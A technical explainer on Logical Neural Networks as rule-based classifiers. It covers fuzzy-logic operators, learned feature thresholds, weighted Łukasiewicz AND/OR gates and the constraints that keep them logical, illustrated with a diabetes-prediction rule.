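# Logical Neural Networks as interpretable classifiers: learned weights and thresholds in logical rules

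## What a Logical Neural Network is

A Logical Neural Network (LNN) is a neural network in which every neuron stands for one part of a logical formula. Some neurons stand for statements, such as "glucose is high", and the others for the operations that join statements, such as AND and OR. Researchers at IBM introduced the design in 2020 as a general reasoning system. A smaller version works as a classifier. Someone writes the form of a rule, training sets its weights and thresholds, and a person can still read the finished model as a rule.

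### Classification with rules

A classifier takes a list of measurements for a case, called features, and assigns the case to a class. For a patient, the features might be plasma glucose, age and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), and the classes might be "diabetes" and "no diabetes". Training means adjusting the numbers inside the classifier using cases whose correct class is known.

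One very old kind of classifier is a rule:

IF glucose is high AND BMI is high, THEN diabetes.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fitted this rule as one of five LNN models of diabetes. "Glucose is high" is a predicate, a statement that is true or false depending on the patient. The part after IF is the body of the rule, and the part after THEN is the head. When every predicate in the body is true, the head is also true. When the body is false, the rule does not determine whether the head is true, since a patient with normal glucose might have diabetes for some other reason. But a classifier must give a prediction for every patient, so it treats a false body as "no diabetes".

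The rule doesn't specify where "high" begins or whether glucose should count for more than BMI. An LNN classifier learns both from data.

### Why Boolean AND gives gradients nothing to work with

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the error, then moves the number in the direction that reduces the error. This requires a slope, which Boolean logic lacks because its statements can only have the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). AND, for example, returns 1 only when both inputs are 1.

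Suppose the cut-off for "high" glucose sits at 125 and a diabetic patient with a high BMI has a reading of 118. The rule returns 0, which is wrong. Lower the cut-off to 124 and it still returns 0. Nothing changes until the cut-off passes 118, at which point the output jumps to 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient descent never finds out that lowering the cut-off was a good idea. (Decision trees avoid the problem by searching through possible cut-offs instead of sliding them, which is a perfectly good way to learn rules but does not use gradients.)

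The usual repair comes from fuzzy logic, which allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1. "Glucose is high" might have truth value 0.9 for one patient and 0.2 for another. AND then has to become a function of two such numbers. The standard candidates are the t-norms, which van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, define by four properties:

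- the order of the inputs does not matter;
- the grouping does not matter when there are three or more inputs;
- raising an input never lowers the output;
- combining any value a with 1 gives back a.

Each t-norm also defines an OR through the identity "a OR b = NOT (NOT a AND NOT b)", where NOT a is 1 − a. Here are the three common t-norms applied to a patient whose "glucose is high" has truth value 0.9 and whose "BMI is high" has truth value 0.6.

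| Version | a AND b | 0.9 AND 0.6 | a OR b | 0.9 OR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 0.54 | a + b − a × b | 0.96 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.5 | min(1, a + b) | 1 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | max(a, b) | 0.9 |

The product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz versions of AND all agree with Boolean logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. They can differ a lot for inputs in between. When both inputs are 0.5, the result is 0.25 under product, 0.5 under Gödel and 0 under Łukasiewicz.

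The three versions of AND also produce different gradients during training. Raising the BMI value from 0.60 to 0.61 increases the product by 0.009, while the same increase in the glucose value adds only 0.006. Gödel's AND depends only on the smaller input, here the BMI value, so the glucose value gets no gradient. Łukasiewicz's AND responds equally to both inputs when their sum exceeds 1, but below that its output and gradient are both 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same three patterns and adds that the product's gradients fade when an input approaches 0.

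With any of the three, a learned cut-off feeding into the AND receives a gradient, so the rule can be trained. But the AND itself has no parameters to learn. Jiang, Gurajada and colleagues (2021), in *LNN-EL*, make this their main complaint about the product, because its behaviour between 0 and 1 stays the same whatever the data. Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, cite an earlier comparison in which the product t-norm gave the best results at rule learning, and conclude that the learning procedure should choose the form of AND instead of the user.

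In a classifier, a t-norm also cannot treat glucose as more important than BMI, because by definition swapping the two values leaves its output unchanged. Even t-norms with an adjustable parameter, such as those in the Yager family, have this symmetry. Weighting the inputs unequally therefore requires an operator that is not a t-norm. An LNN uses a Łukasiewicz-style AND with a separate learned weight on each input.

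### Neurons as logic gates

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first artificial neuron in 1943 as a model of logic gates. Riegel (2021) traces the steps from that neuron to the LNN in a set of IBM slides titled *Neural=Symbolic*. The 1943 neuron adds up inputs of 0 or 1 and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND, because the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR.

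Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 added learned weights, so training could turn an AND gate into a different function. If glucose has a weight of 2 and BMI a weight of 1, a neuron with a threshold of 2.5 computes AND, because the two inputs together reach 3 and neither exceeds 2.5 alone. With a threshold of 1.5, glucose fires the neuron by itself, so the neuron computes "glucose is high" even if it is still labeled "AND". A weighted neuron is an AND gate only for certain combinations of weights and threshold, and ordinary training doesn't keep the neuron within those combinations. Later networks replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve so that they could be trained with gradients. Their outputs were no longer just 0 or 1, which made the neurons even less like logic gates.

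Some researchers tried to keep the connection. In 1994, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, which translated expert rules into a starting network and then trained it. According to *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), nobody could extract the rules after training, because training had spread the knowledge across many neurons. In 1993, Witold Pedrycz had defined neurons with explicit fuzzy AND and OR and learnable weights. His convention for the AND neuron now looks backwards, since a weight of 0 meant that the input counted and a weight of 1 meant that it did not.

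The IBM design addresses that kind of drift. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) creates one neuron for each logical operation in each formula and one for each distinct proposition, and connects them to match the formula's structure. The body of the glucose-and-BMI rule becomes three neurons: one for "glucose is high", one for "BMI is high", and an AND neuron that takes those two as inputs. Inequalities on the weights keep the AND neuron behaving as AND, at least for inputs that are clearly true or clearly false. Because the network has the same structure as the formula, it doesn't need to be translated back into logic.

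LNNs are self-interpretable, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term, because the structure that makes the prediction also provides the explanation. When a separate method explains an ordinary network after training, the explanation may misdescribe what the network does. An LNN avoids that risk, but readers can still misinterpret its numbers.

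### The full system: truth bounds and inference in both directions

The 2020 system, which does more than classify, gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound on the truth value of its statement. The truth level, α, sets how close to 1 counts as true. With α at 0.8, a statement is true when both bounds are at least 0.8, false when both are at most 0.2, and unknown when the lower bound is at most 0.2 and the upper is at least 0.8. A lower bound above the upper one indicates a contradiction. For example, if a patient has a truth value of 0.9 for "glucose is high" and no BMI on file, "BMI is high" gets the bounds 0 and 1. The plain Łukasiewicz AND of the two statements then has the bounds 0 and 0.9, so it is also unknown.

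That calculation runs upward, from statements to formulas, but the full system also runs downward. Suppose the rule is certainly true, the patient certainly does not have diabetes, and "glucose is high" has truth value 0.9. The body of the rule must then be false, because a true body would make the head true. Since glucose is high, BMI must not be. In Łukasiewicz arithmetic, max(0, 0.9 + b − 1) has to equal 0, so the truth value b of "BMI is high" can be anything from 0 to 0.1. The system needs bounds because running a gate backwards often gives a range like this one. Upward and downward passes alternate until the bounds stop moving. Each pass can only tighten them, so the process cannot oscillate, and Riegel and colleagues prove that it converges in finite time to within any chosen tolerance.

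They tested it mainly on reasoning. They took 937 common-sense problems from a standard library for theorem provers and removed those that used functions or equality, which the system could not handle. It proved all 25 that remained. This is a small sample, and Riegel adds that the procedure is sound but not complete, so it can miss conclusions that do follow, because it does not track how truth values depend on one another. These tests of deduction do not measure how well an LNN predicts diabetes.

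### The part that classifiers use

LNN classifiers keep the weighted gates but drop most of the full LNN's other features. Each neuron holds a single truth value, and the network makes one upward pass from features to class. Sen and colleagues use this version to learn rules from tables of facts. Jiang and colleagues use it to score candidate meanings, such as whether "Titanic" in a question refers to the ship or the film. Lu and colleagues use it to predict diabetes.

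The simplification is reasonable for classification, because a classifier always predicts an unknown class from known features and there is little need to reason backwards from class to features. However, a network with a single value per neuron can no longer represent "unknown" or flag a contradiction. If a patient has no BMI on file, for example, some number has to be filled in.

The top of the network outputs a score between 0 and 1, which a cut-off converts into a yes or no. Arizona State University's *Supplement to Chapter 6*, a textbook companion, suggests using validation data to choose the cut-off that gives the desired balance between precision and recall. Lu and colleagues report both of these measures and three others. To see how the measures differ, suppose that 35 of 100 patients have diabetes and a classifier flags 24 of the 100, 18 of them correctly.

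- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right: 18 diabetic and 59 healthy patients, so 77%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 18 of 24, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags: 18 of 35, or 51%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 61%.
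- **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Accuracy overstates how well a classifier performs when one class is common. In this group, a model that never flags anybody is 65% accurate but has a recall of zero. Of the five measures, only AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

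### Other models called LNN

Several unrelated models are called "LNN". Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, presents a "Logic Neural Network (LNN)" in which training selects one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates for each neuron. Chen leaves IBM's model out of the comparison because its gates must be specified beforehand. *A Logical Neural Network Structure With More Direct Mapping From Logical Relations* (2021) uses IBM's exact name and abbreviation for a different design, with its own kinds of neurons and links, and demonstrates it on rules for diagnosing bone disease.

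Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses ŁNN, and in places LNN, for networks in which training pushes the weights towards exactly −1, 0 or 1. These networks are closely related to IBM's model. With suitable biases, their neurons compute Łukasiewicz's AND and OR exactly, but whole-number weights cannot make one condition count somewhat more than another. The similarly named Neural Logic Networks of Perreault and colleagues build on the product t-norm. Their weights are probabilities that an input belongs in the rule, so a weight of 0.8 means something different there than in IBM's model.

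## Turning a measurement into a truth value

An LNN's gates accept only numbers between 0 and 1, so a glucose reading of 148 goes through two steps before it reaches the AND gate. The first maps the reading into that range. The second compares the result with the feature threshold, θ, and produces a truth value for "glucose is high".

### Scaling a feature

The usual method is min–max scaling, which uses the smallest and largest values of a feature in the training data:

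f = (x − min) / (max − min)

The smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Jiang and colleagues scale some of their features this way. Lu and colleagues state that their inputs lie in [0, 1] but give no formula, so the conversions below assume min–max. Running the formula backwards turns a learned threshold into clinical units:

x = min + θ × (max − min)

Glucose in the diabetes data runs from 0 to 199, so θ = 0.5 corresponds to a reading of 99.5. Age runs from 21 to 81, so the same θ corresponds to 51 years. In the table below, the minimum, median and maximum come from Lu and colleagues, and the last two columns apply the two formulas to them. (The diabetes pedigree function is a score for family history.)

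| Feature | Minimum | Median | Maximum | Median after scaling | θ = 0.5 in original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0 | 117 | 199 | 0.59 | 99.5 |
| BMI | 0 | 32 | 67.1 | 0.48 | 33.6 |
| Age | 21 | 29 | 81 | 0.13 | 51 |
| Diabetes pedigree function | 0.078 | 0.3725 | 2.42 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Insulin | 0 | 30.5 | 846 | 0.04 | 423 |

A threshold of 0.5 is below the median for glucose and about 14 times the median for insulin. The difference comes from outliers in insulin. The highest reading, 846, sets the top of the scale, so half of the patients have f below 0.04, where the model can hardly distinguish them. One remedy is to cap the feature, for example at its 99th percentile. Another is to replace each reading with its rank, so that θ = 0.5 always means the median. But ranking discards the distances between readings, so a step of 0.1 could be a few units of insulin in one part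 of the scale and several hundred in another.

The minimum matters too. A glucose of 0 is a missing value coded as zero. If the minimum were a real reading of 50, θ = 0.5 would correspond to 124.5 instead of 99.5. Readers therefore need the minimum and maximum to interpret a published θ. Jiang and colleagues' system rescales some features within each list of candidates, so the same θ corresponds to a different raw number for each list, and one minimum and maximum aren't enough to interpret it.

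### The smooth substitute for a cut-off

The hard cut-off in a Boolean rule gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Jiang and colleagues start from a slightly richer score, which equals f if f > θ and 0 otherwise. Above the cut-off, this score has a slope in f, but as a function of θ, it is still flat except for a jump at θ = f.

The hard score is f multiplied by a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at θ. Jiang and colleagues replace the step with the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The result is

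TL(f, θ) = f · σ(f − θ)

They introduced it for linking names to database entries, and Lu and colleagues use it for every feature in their diabetes models.

Gradient steps could push θ outside [0, 1], the range that contains every patient's reading. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues train an unrestricted number γ and set θ = σ(γ). A γ of 0 gives θ = 0.5, and a γ of 2 gives 0.88. Without this restriction, a network can learn a useless condition. For example, *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) prints the rules that another kind of rule network learned from a breast cancer dataset, including the condition "feature_0 > −269.84". The dataset contains ages, body mass indices and blood measurements, none of which can be negative, so that condition is true for everybody.

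Write s for σ(f − θ). The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), and the product and chain rules give

- ∂TL/∂f = s + f · s(1 − s)
- ∂TL/∂θ = −f · s(1 − s)
- ∂TL/∂γ = −f · s(1 − s) · θ(1 − θ)

A higher reading always raises the truth value and a higher θ always lowers it, as expected of a threshold. However, the threshold receives only a weak gradient. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, the slope is never steeper than 0.25 in θ or 0.0625 in γ. For f = 0.6 and θ = 0.5, the slopes in f, θ and γ are 0.67, −0.15 and −0.04.

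### Does TL act as a threshold?

The table compares the hard score, TL, and a steeper sigmoid by putting numbers into the formula with θ set to 0.5. The figures here and in the next subsection are direct calculations, not results from Jiang and colleagues or from Lu and colleagues.

| f | Hard score | TL | σ(20(f − θ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
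| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

TL has no jump or bend at θ. In clinical units, with the threshold at a glucose of 99.5, a patient at 95 gets a truth value of 0.236, a patient at 105 gets 0.267, and a patient at 115 gets 0.300. The truth value rises by 0.031 from 95 to 105, across the threshold, and by 0.033 from 105 to 115, entirely above it.

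The cause is the scale. Both f and θ lie between 0 and 1, so their difference stays between −1 and 1, and over that stretch the sigmoid is nearly a straight line from 0.27 to 0.73. Replacing it with the line 1/2 + z/4 gives

TL(f, θ) ≈ (1/2 − θ/4) · f + f²/4

Here θ only changes the multiplier on f, from 1/2 when θ = 0 to 1/4 when θ = 1, so it acts more like a second weight with little effect than a cut-off. At f = 0.6, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the output only from 0.34 to 0.29.

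TL also cannot exceed σ(1), or about 0.73, which it reaches when f = 1 and θ = 0. At a truth level of 0.8, no glucose reading could make "glucose is high" count as true. This weakens the logical constraints on the gates, because they apply to inputs that are clearly true or false. At a truth level of 0.7, the highest reading in the dataset would qualify only if θ were below about 0.15.

This need not harm a system that ranks candidates, as Jiang and colleagues' does, because TL always rises with f and so keeps the order of the candidates on each feature. It becomes a problem when people read θ as a clinical cut-off. Lu and colleagues do this when they compare their learned glucose thresholds with the median of 117 and conclude that "even modest elevations" can contribute to a positive prediction. Every difference in glucose contributes, including modest elevations, whatever the value of θ.

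### Steeper sigmoids and their cost

The obvious fix is to multiply the difference by a steepness k, which gives σ(k(f − θ)). With k = 20 and θ = 0.5, the truth value is 0.12 at f = 0.4 and 0.88 at f = 0.6, as the table shows. This version behaves recognisably as a threshold, and its outputs come close to 0 and 1. It also drops the factor f, so a glucose of 190 counts for no more than one of 160, which may or may not be an improvement, depending on the disease.

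The drawback is that the gradient shrinks quickly with distance from the threshold. With k = 20, the slope in θ has a size of 5 for a patient exactly at the threshold, 2.1 for a patient 0.1 away and 0.05 for a patient 0.3 away, which is 60 points on the glucose scale. (TL's slope for that last patient, at f = 0.8, is 0.20.) With k = 100, the slope is 25 at the threshold and falls to 0.005 at a distance of 0.1. If the threshold starts in the wrong place, nearly all of its gradient therefore comes from a handful of patients close to it, each with a very large slope.

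Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, trained an LNN to control a simulated air conditioner. Sharper sigmoids brought the rule closer to a true if/then choice but made training numerically unstable, so the researchers started with a very smooth sigmoid and sharpened it after each run of the simulation. The network learned to switch the cooling on when the room was hot and to ignore a decoy condition with random truth values. The test was easy because the best possible answer was a crisp rule by construction, but the same schedule would work for thresholds in a classifier.

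### How other rule networks find cut-offs

Gradual sharpening is common outside LNNs. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022) divides the input to the sigmoid by a "temperature" that falls during training, which has the same effect as raising k, and switches to a true step for testing. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) does the same, but learns a slope for each threshold as well as its position. This switch can change predictions if the sigmoid is not yet sharp enough. At k = 20, for example, a patient 0.02 above the threshold has a truth value of 0.60 during training and 1 afterwards.

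A second family of methods keeps the hard step throughout training and replaces its gradient. The straight-through estimator calculates predictions with the hard step but uses the slope of a smooth function to compute the gradient. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes and uses gradient grafting, which runs a discrete and a continuous model side by side, measures the error on the discrete model's output, and sends the gradient back through the continuous one. The finished rules are therefore the same ones that were evaluated during training.

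The starting position matters in all of these methods, because only nearby cases affect how a sharp threshold is trained. Some methods therefore give each feature several spread-out cut-offs. Perreault and colleagues space theirs evenly over the feature's range and learn a position and a sharpness for each. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez start theirs at quantiles, so every segment of the scale begins with the same share of the training cases, which also deals with outliers. Their model, FLARE, divides a feature into overlapping labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", whose truth values always add up to 1. In their example from census data, a 27-year-old is "young" to degree 0.92 and "young adult" to degree 0.08. Training adjusts the lengths of the segments instead of moving the cut-offs directly, so the cut-offs cannot swap places or leave the range of the data.

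Cut-offs can also be fixed before training. *Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM classifier built from the same weighted Łukasiewicz gates as the LNN. Its tuning procedure had the option of first taking cut-offs from decision trees, and selected it on all 22 datasets. This is good evidence for giving the gates crisp inputs, but not against learning thresholds by gradient descent, because the search only compared using this preprocessing with leaving it out. *TT-Sparse* (2026) also needs its features encoded in advance and lists this as a limitation.

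*WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. On a particle-physics dataset, learned cut-offs consistently beat fixed ones placed according to the data's distribution when each feature had only a few cut-offs. An LNN condition has exactly one, so its position should matter a good deal. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez provide some evidence against this, because they found that random rules with learned weights were already more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested, so most of the accuracy came from weighting the rules. But a large collection of rules can make up for a badly placed cut-off in any one of them, and a classifier with the single rule "glucose is high AND BMI is high" has no other rules to compensate.

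The most accurate cut-off may be awkward to read. *BoolXLLM* (2026) contrasts "age > 36.33", a typical result of automatic methods, with "age > 35", which a language model proposed from a description of the feature and the task. Rounding a learned threshold would have much the same effect, provided someone checks that accuracy doesn't drop.

### Low values and middle ranges

Everything so far assumes that high readings point to the disease, but for some features low readings do, as with oxygen saturation and many lung diseases. An LNN's weights cannot be negative, so a gate can't learn this from data, and whoever writes the rule must add a NOT or flip the feature by replacing f with 1 − f. The two are equivalent with a steep sigmoid, if θ is also replaced with 1 − θ, but not with TL. At θ = 0.5, NOT TL gives a patient with f = 0.1 a truth value of 0.96 and a patient with f = 0.9 a value of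 0.46, so the condition never gets close to false. Flipping the feature gives 0.54 and 0.04, so it never gets close to true. Carrow and colleagues avoid the choice by allowing negative weights, which their gates treat as NOT, so their network can learn the direction from the data.

A harmful middle range needs two thresholds. Suppose a disease mostly strikes people in the middle of the age scale, between θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7. The natural rule is "age is above 0.3 AND NOT age is above 0.7". Here is what the plain Łukasiewicz AND makes of it:

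| f | With TL | With σ(20(f − θ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The steep version selects patients in the middle of the age range, but the TL version gives its highest score to the oldest patient, whom the rule is supposed to exclude.

Rule networks that handle such ranges well have intervals built into their design. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) uses a smooth "between a and b" function that sharpens into a true interval as the temperature falls. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) gives each feature a set of bins with learned centres, soft during training and hard afterwards. FLARE includes "medium" as one of its labels. If instead both extremes are harmful, as very low and very high BMI can be, the rule needs an OR of a low condition and a high one. A rule template with a single "BMI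 > θ" condition cannot express this, whatever the value of θ.

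## The weighted AND and OR gates

Thresholding gives each patient a truth value for every condition in the rule, and the gates combine those values into a score. An AND gate starts from its bias and subtracts a penalty for each condition that is not fully true. An OR gate does the same calculation with every truth value reversed.

### The AND gate

For n inputs x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, the output is

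AND = max(0, min(1, β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)))

The term 1 − xᵢ is the shortfall of input i, or how far it is from fully true. The gate multiplies each input's shortfall by its weight and subtracts the sum from the bias. The max and min then clip the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if "glucose is high" has a truth value of 0.8 and a weight of 2, the gate subtracts 0.4 for that input. If its truth value were 1, the gate would subtract 0 for any weight.

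With a bias of 1 and two weights of 1, the sum inside the brackets is 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1, which is the Łukasiewicz AND. Riegel and colleagues point out that a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating a condition that many times. For example, a weight of 2 on glucose and 1 on BMI gives the same output as the unweighted Łukasiewicz version of "glucose is high AND glucose is high AND BMI is high". Repeating a condition changes nothing in Boolean logic, but Łukasiewicz logic subtracts the condition's shortfall from 1 each time the condition appears.

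Raising the bias by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 unless the output is clipped, so a larger bias makes an AND gate easier to satisfy. A large enough bias turns it into a different gate. With two weights of 1, a bias of 2 gives min(1, a + b), the Łukasiewicz OR, while a bias of 3 gives 1 for every patient and a bias of 0 gives 0 for every patient. Leandro proves a version of this in different notation: when a neuron adds two inputs with weights of 1, only two whole-number biases give an output that varies, and they produce AND and OR. In Leandro's networks, one can therefore round each bias to a whole number and identify the operation from it. IBM's model also allows any bias in between, so something else has to ensure that a gate labelled "AND" still behaves as an AND.

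Riegel rearranges the sum in the AND gate as Σ wᵢxᵢ − (Σ wᵢ − β), so the gate is an ordinary neuron with a threshold of Σ wᵢ − β and a clipped output. It behaves as a logical AND only because its weights and bias are restricted.

### The OR gate

The OR gate follows from the identity "a OR b = NOT (NOT a AND NOT b)". Replacing each xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ turns its shortfall into xᵢ, so the AND gate returns β − Σ wᵢxᵢ, clipped. Subtracting that from 1 gives

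OR = max(0, min(1, 1 − β + Σ wᵢxᵢ))

The weighted OR gate starts from 1 − β, where β is the bias, and adds each input's truth value multiplied by its weight. With a bias of 1 and weights of 1, it returns min(1, a + b) for inputs a and b, which is the Łukasiewicz OR.

A larger bias β raises the output of an AND gate but lowers the output of an OR gate. Riegel and colleagues describe the bias as the "difficulty" of satisfying an operation, which is fair as long as readers remember that a higher β makes an AND easier to satisfy and an OR harder. This reversal is one good reason to call the bias "somewhat less interpretable" than the weights, as Arizona State University's supplement does.

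### Deriving the logical constraints

The constraints extend the four-row truth table of Boolean AND to truth values between 0 and 1. A value counts as true if it is at least the truth level α, and as false if it is at most 1 − α. Sen and colleagues write out what each row requires. If either input is false, the output must be false, and if both are true, the output must be true.

Each row covers infinitely many pairs of inputs, but the gate's output never falls when an input rises, so checking the worst case is enough. Suppose input i is false. The output is highest when xᵢ sits at the very top of the false range, 1 − α, and every other input is 1. Only input i has a shortfall, and its size is α, so the output before clipping is β − αwᵢ. Now suppose that every input is true. The output is lowest when they all sit at exactly α, each with a shortfall of 1 − α. This gives the logical constraints:

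- **wᵢ ≥ 0, for each input.** A negative weight would mean that a higher truth value for "BMI is high" lowered the output, so the gate would contain a hidden NOT. The worst-case argument would also fail.
- **β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α, for each input.** This forbids a gate that other conditions can satisfy while condition i is false. Every input gets a veto, so no weight may be too small for the bias.
- **β − (1 − α) Σ wᵢ ≥ α.** This forbids a gate that comes out false or undecided when all its conditions are true. The bias has to cover all the small shortfalls added together.

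The row with two false inputs needs no separate constraint, because the constraints for the rows with one false input already imply it. Clipping also makes no difference, since both limits lie between 0 and 1.

For an OR gate, the same reasoning gives 1 − β + αwᵢ ≥ α and 1 − β + (1 − α) Σ wᵢ ≤ 1 − α. These rearrange to the same two inequalities as for AND, so the same check works for both gates.

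A gate that satisfies the constraints gives a clearly true or false output when its inputs are clearly true or false, so the next gate also receives clear inputs. Riegel and colleagues conclude that the entire network then agrees with Boolean logic, however many layers it has. The plain Łukasiewicz AND lacks this property. At α = 0.9, two inputs of 0.9 both count as true, but their Łukasiewicz AND is 0.8, which is below α, and the AND of ten such inputs is 0.

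### A worked gate

Take a glucose-and-BMI gate with β = 1.4, a weight of 3 on glucose and 1.5 on BMI, and α = 0.9. Both weights are positive. The other constraints are

- glucose veto: 1.4 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3, which is below 0.1;
- BMI veto: 1.4 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.05, which is below 0.1;
- all true: 1.4 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.95, which is above 0.9.

The gate passes. Here are its outputs for four patients, with the plain Łukasiewicz AND for comparison.

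| Glucose is high | BMI is high | Calculation | Output | Łukasiewicz AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 − 1.2 − 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 − 0 − 1.35 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The second and third patients have the same two truth values in opposite order. Every t-norm gives them the same score, but this gate gives the second patient 0.5 and the third 0.05, because a shortfall in glucose lowers the score twice as much as an equal shortfall in BMI. The third patient's result counts as false because it is below 0.1, although neither input counts as false. The constraints allow this because they restrict the output only when at least one input is false or all of them are true. The fourth patient shows that a false BMI input still makes the output false, despite BMI's smaller weight.

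The linear region of this gate is the set of patients whose penalties add up to more than 0.4 and less than 1.4. The output is 1 below 0.4 and 0 above 1.4. For a patient with BMI at 1, the linear region lies between glucose truth values of 0.53 and 0.87, so glucose values of 0.9 and 1 both give an output of 1.

The same numbers make a valid OR gate, whose output is −0.4 + 3x₁ + 1.5x₂, clipped to between 0 and 1. The output is 0.05 when both inputs are 0.1, and 0.95 when the first is 0 and the second is 0.9, so the input with the smaller weight can make the gate true on its own.

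### What the truth level controls

The user picks α before training. The constraints don't cover cases where no input is false and at least one is undecided, so α sets how much of its behaviour the gate can learn from data. Jiang and colleagues describe α as a control on the amount of learning. At α = 0.9 the undecided range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and at α = 0.7 only from 0.3 to 0.7.

A lower α is stricter. The inequalities imply that, when every weight is at least 1 (a condition the next subsection derives), a gate that satisfies the constraints at one α also satisfies them at every higher α. The gate in the worked example satisfies them at any α from about 0.886 upward. At α = 1, the constraints reduce to 1 ≤ β ≤ wᵢ for each input. The guarantee then covers only inputs of exactly 0 or 1, and a smooth threshold never reaches exactly 1.

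There is little advice on how to choose α. Arizona State University's supplement describes good practice for setting it as an open question, and Riegel and colleagues concede that α is hard to interpret in this version of the gate. Jiang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both give its range as 1/2 to 1, but much of that range is unusable.

### Three limits on weights and inputs

Two of the constraints pull against each other. The vetoes require a low bias or large weights, while the all-true constraint requires a high bias or small weights. Write m for the smallest weight and W for the sum of all the weights. The tightest veto belongs to the smallest weight, so

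β ≤ 1 − α + αm and β ≥ α + (1 − α)W

A suitable bias exists only if the upper limit is at least as large as the lower one:

αm − (1 − α)W ≥ 2α − 1

The right-hand side is positive because α is above 1/2. Three limits follow. Riegel and colleagues state the first for a different version of the gate, and a weaker form of the second. The derivations here, the third limit and the table below are calculated directly from the inequalities and are not published results.

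**More inputs need a higher truth level.** The sum W is at least n times the smallest weight m, so m(α − n(1 − α)) must be positive. That requires α > n/(n + 1). Two inputs need α above 0.67, four need it above 0.8 and six need it above 0.86. Sen and colleagues chose 0.8 for a navigation task with two-condition rules, which would have made an AND of four conditions impossible. Nesting two-input gates, as in "(A AND B) AND (C AND D)", avoids this limit because each gate needs α above only 0.67. But Riegel and colleagues note that there are many ways to nest the same conditions, and they prefer a single gate because the resulting tree is simpler. With weighted gates, different groupings also generally give different answers.

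**No weight can reach zero.** A weight of 0 would turn the veto into β ≤ 1 − α, while the all-true constraint needs β ≥ α. Training therefore cannot remove BMI from the rule, even if it is irrelevant. In fact, no weight can fall below 1, because the inequality above gives m ≥ (2α − 1)/(α − n(1 − α)), and the denominator is never larger than the numerator. If a published model has an AND or OR weight below 1, its training must have relaxed the constraints. Jiang and colleagues, for example, report a weight of 0.26 on one branch of a learned rule. The limit also rules out fixing the bias at 1, which Arizona State University's supplement describes as a common recommendation. At any α below 1, a bias of 1 would require every weight to be at least 1 and their sum to be at most 1.

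The weights cannot be very unequal. With two inputs, call the larger weight M. Substituting W = m + M and rearranging gives M ≤ (m − 1)(2α − 1)/(1 − α). At α = 0.9 this is M ≤ 8(m − 1), so the larger weight is less than 8 times the smaller. The worked gate's smaller weight is 1.5, so the other could have been at most 4. With more inputs, the limit applies to the sum of all the weights except the smallest. In a six-input gate at α = 0.9, the largest weight must therefore be less than 4 times the smallest.

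| α | Most inputs allowed | Smallest possible weight, two inputs | Larger weight must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 × the smaller |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 × the smaller |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.14 | 8 × the smaller |
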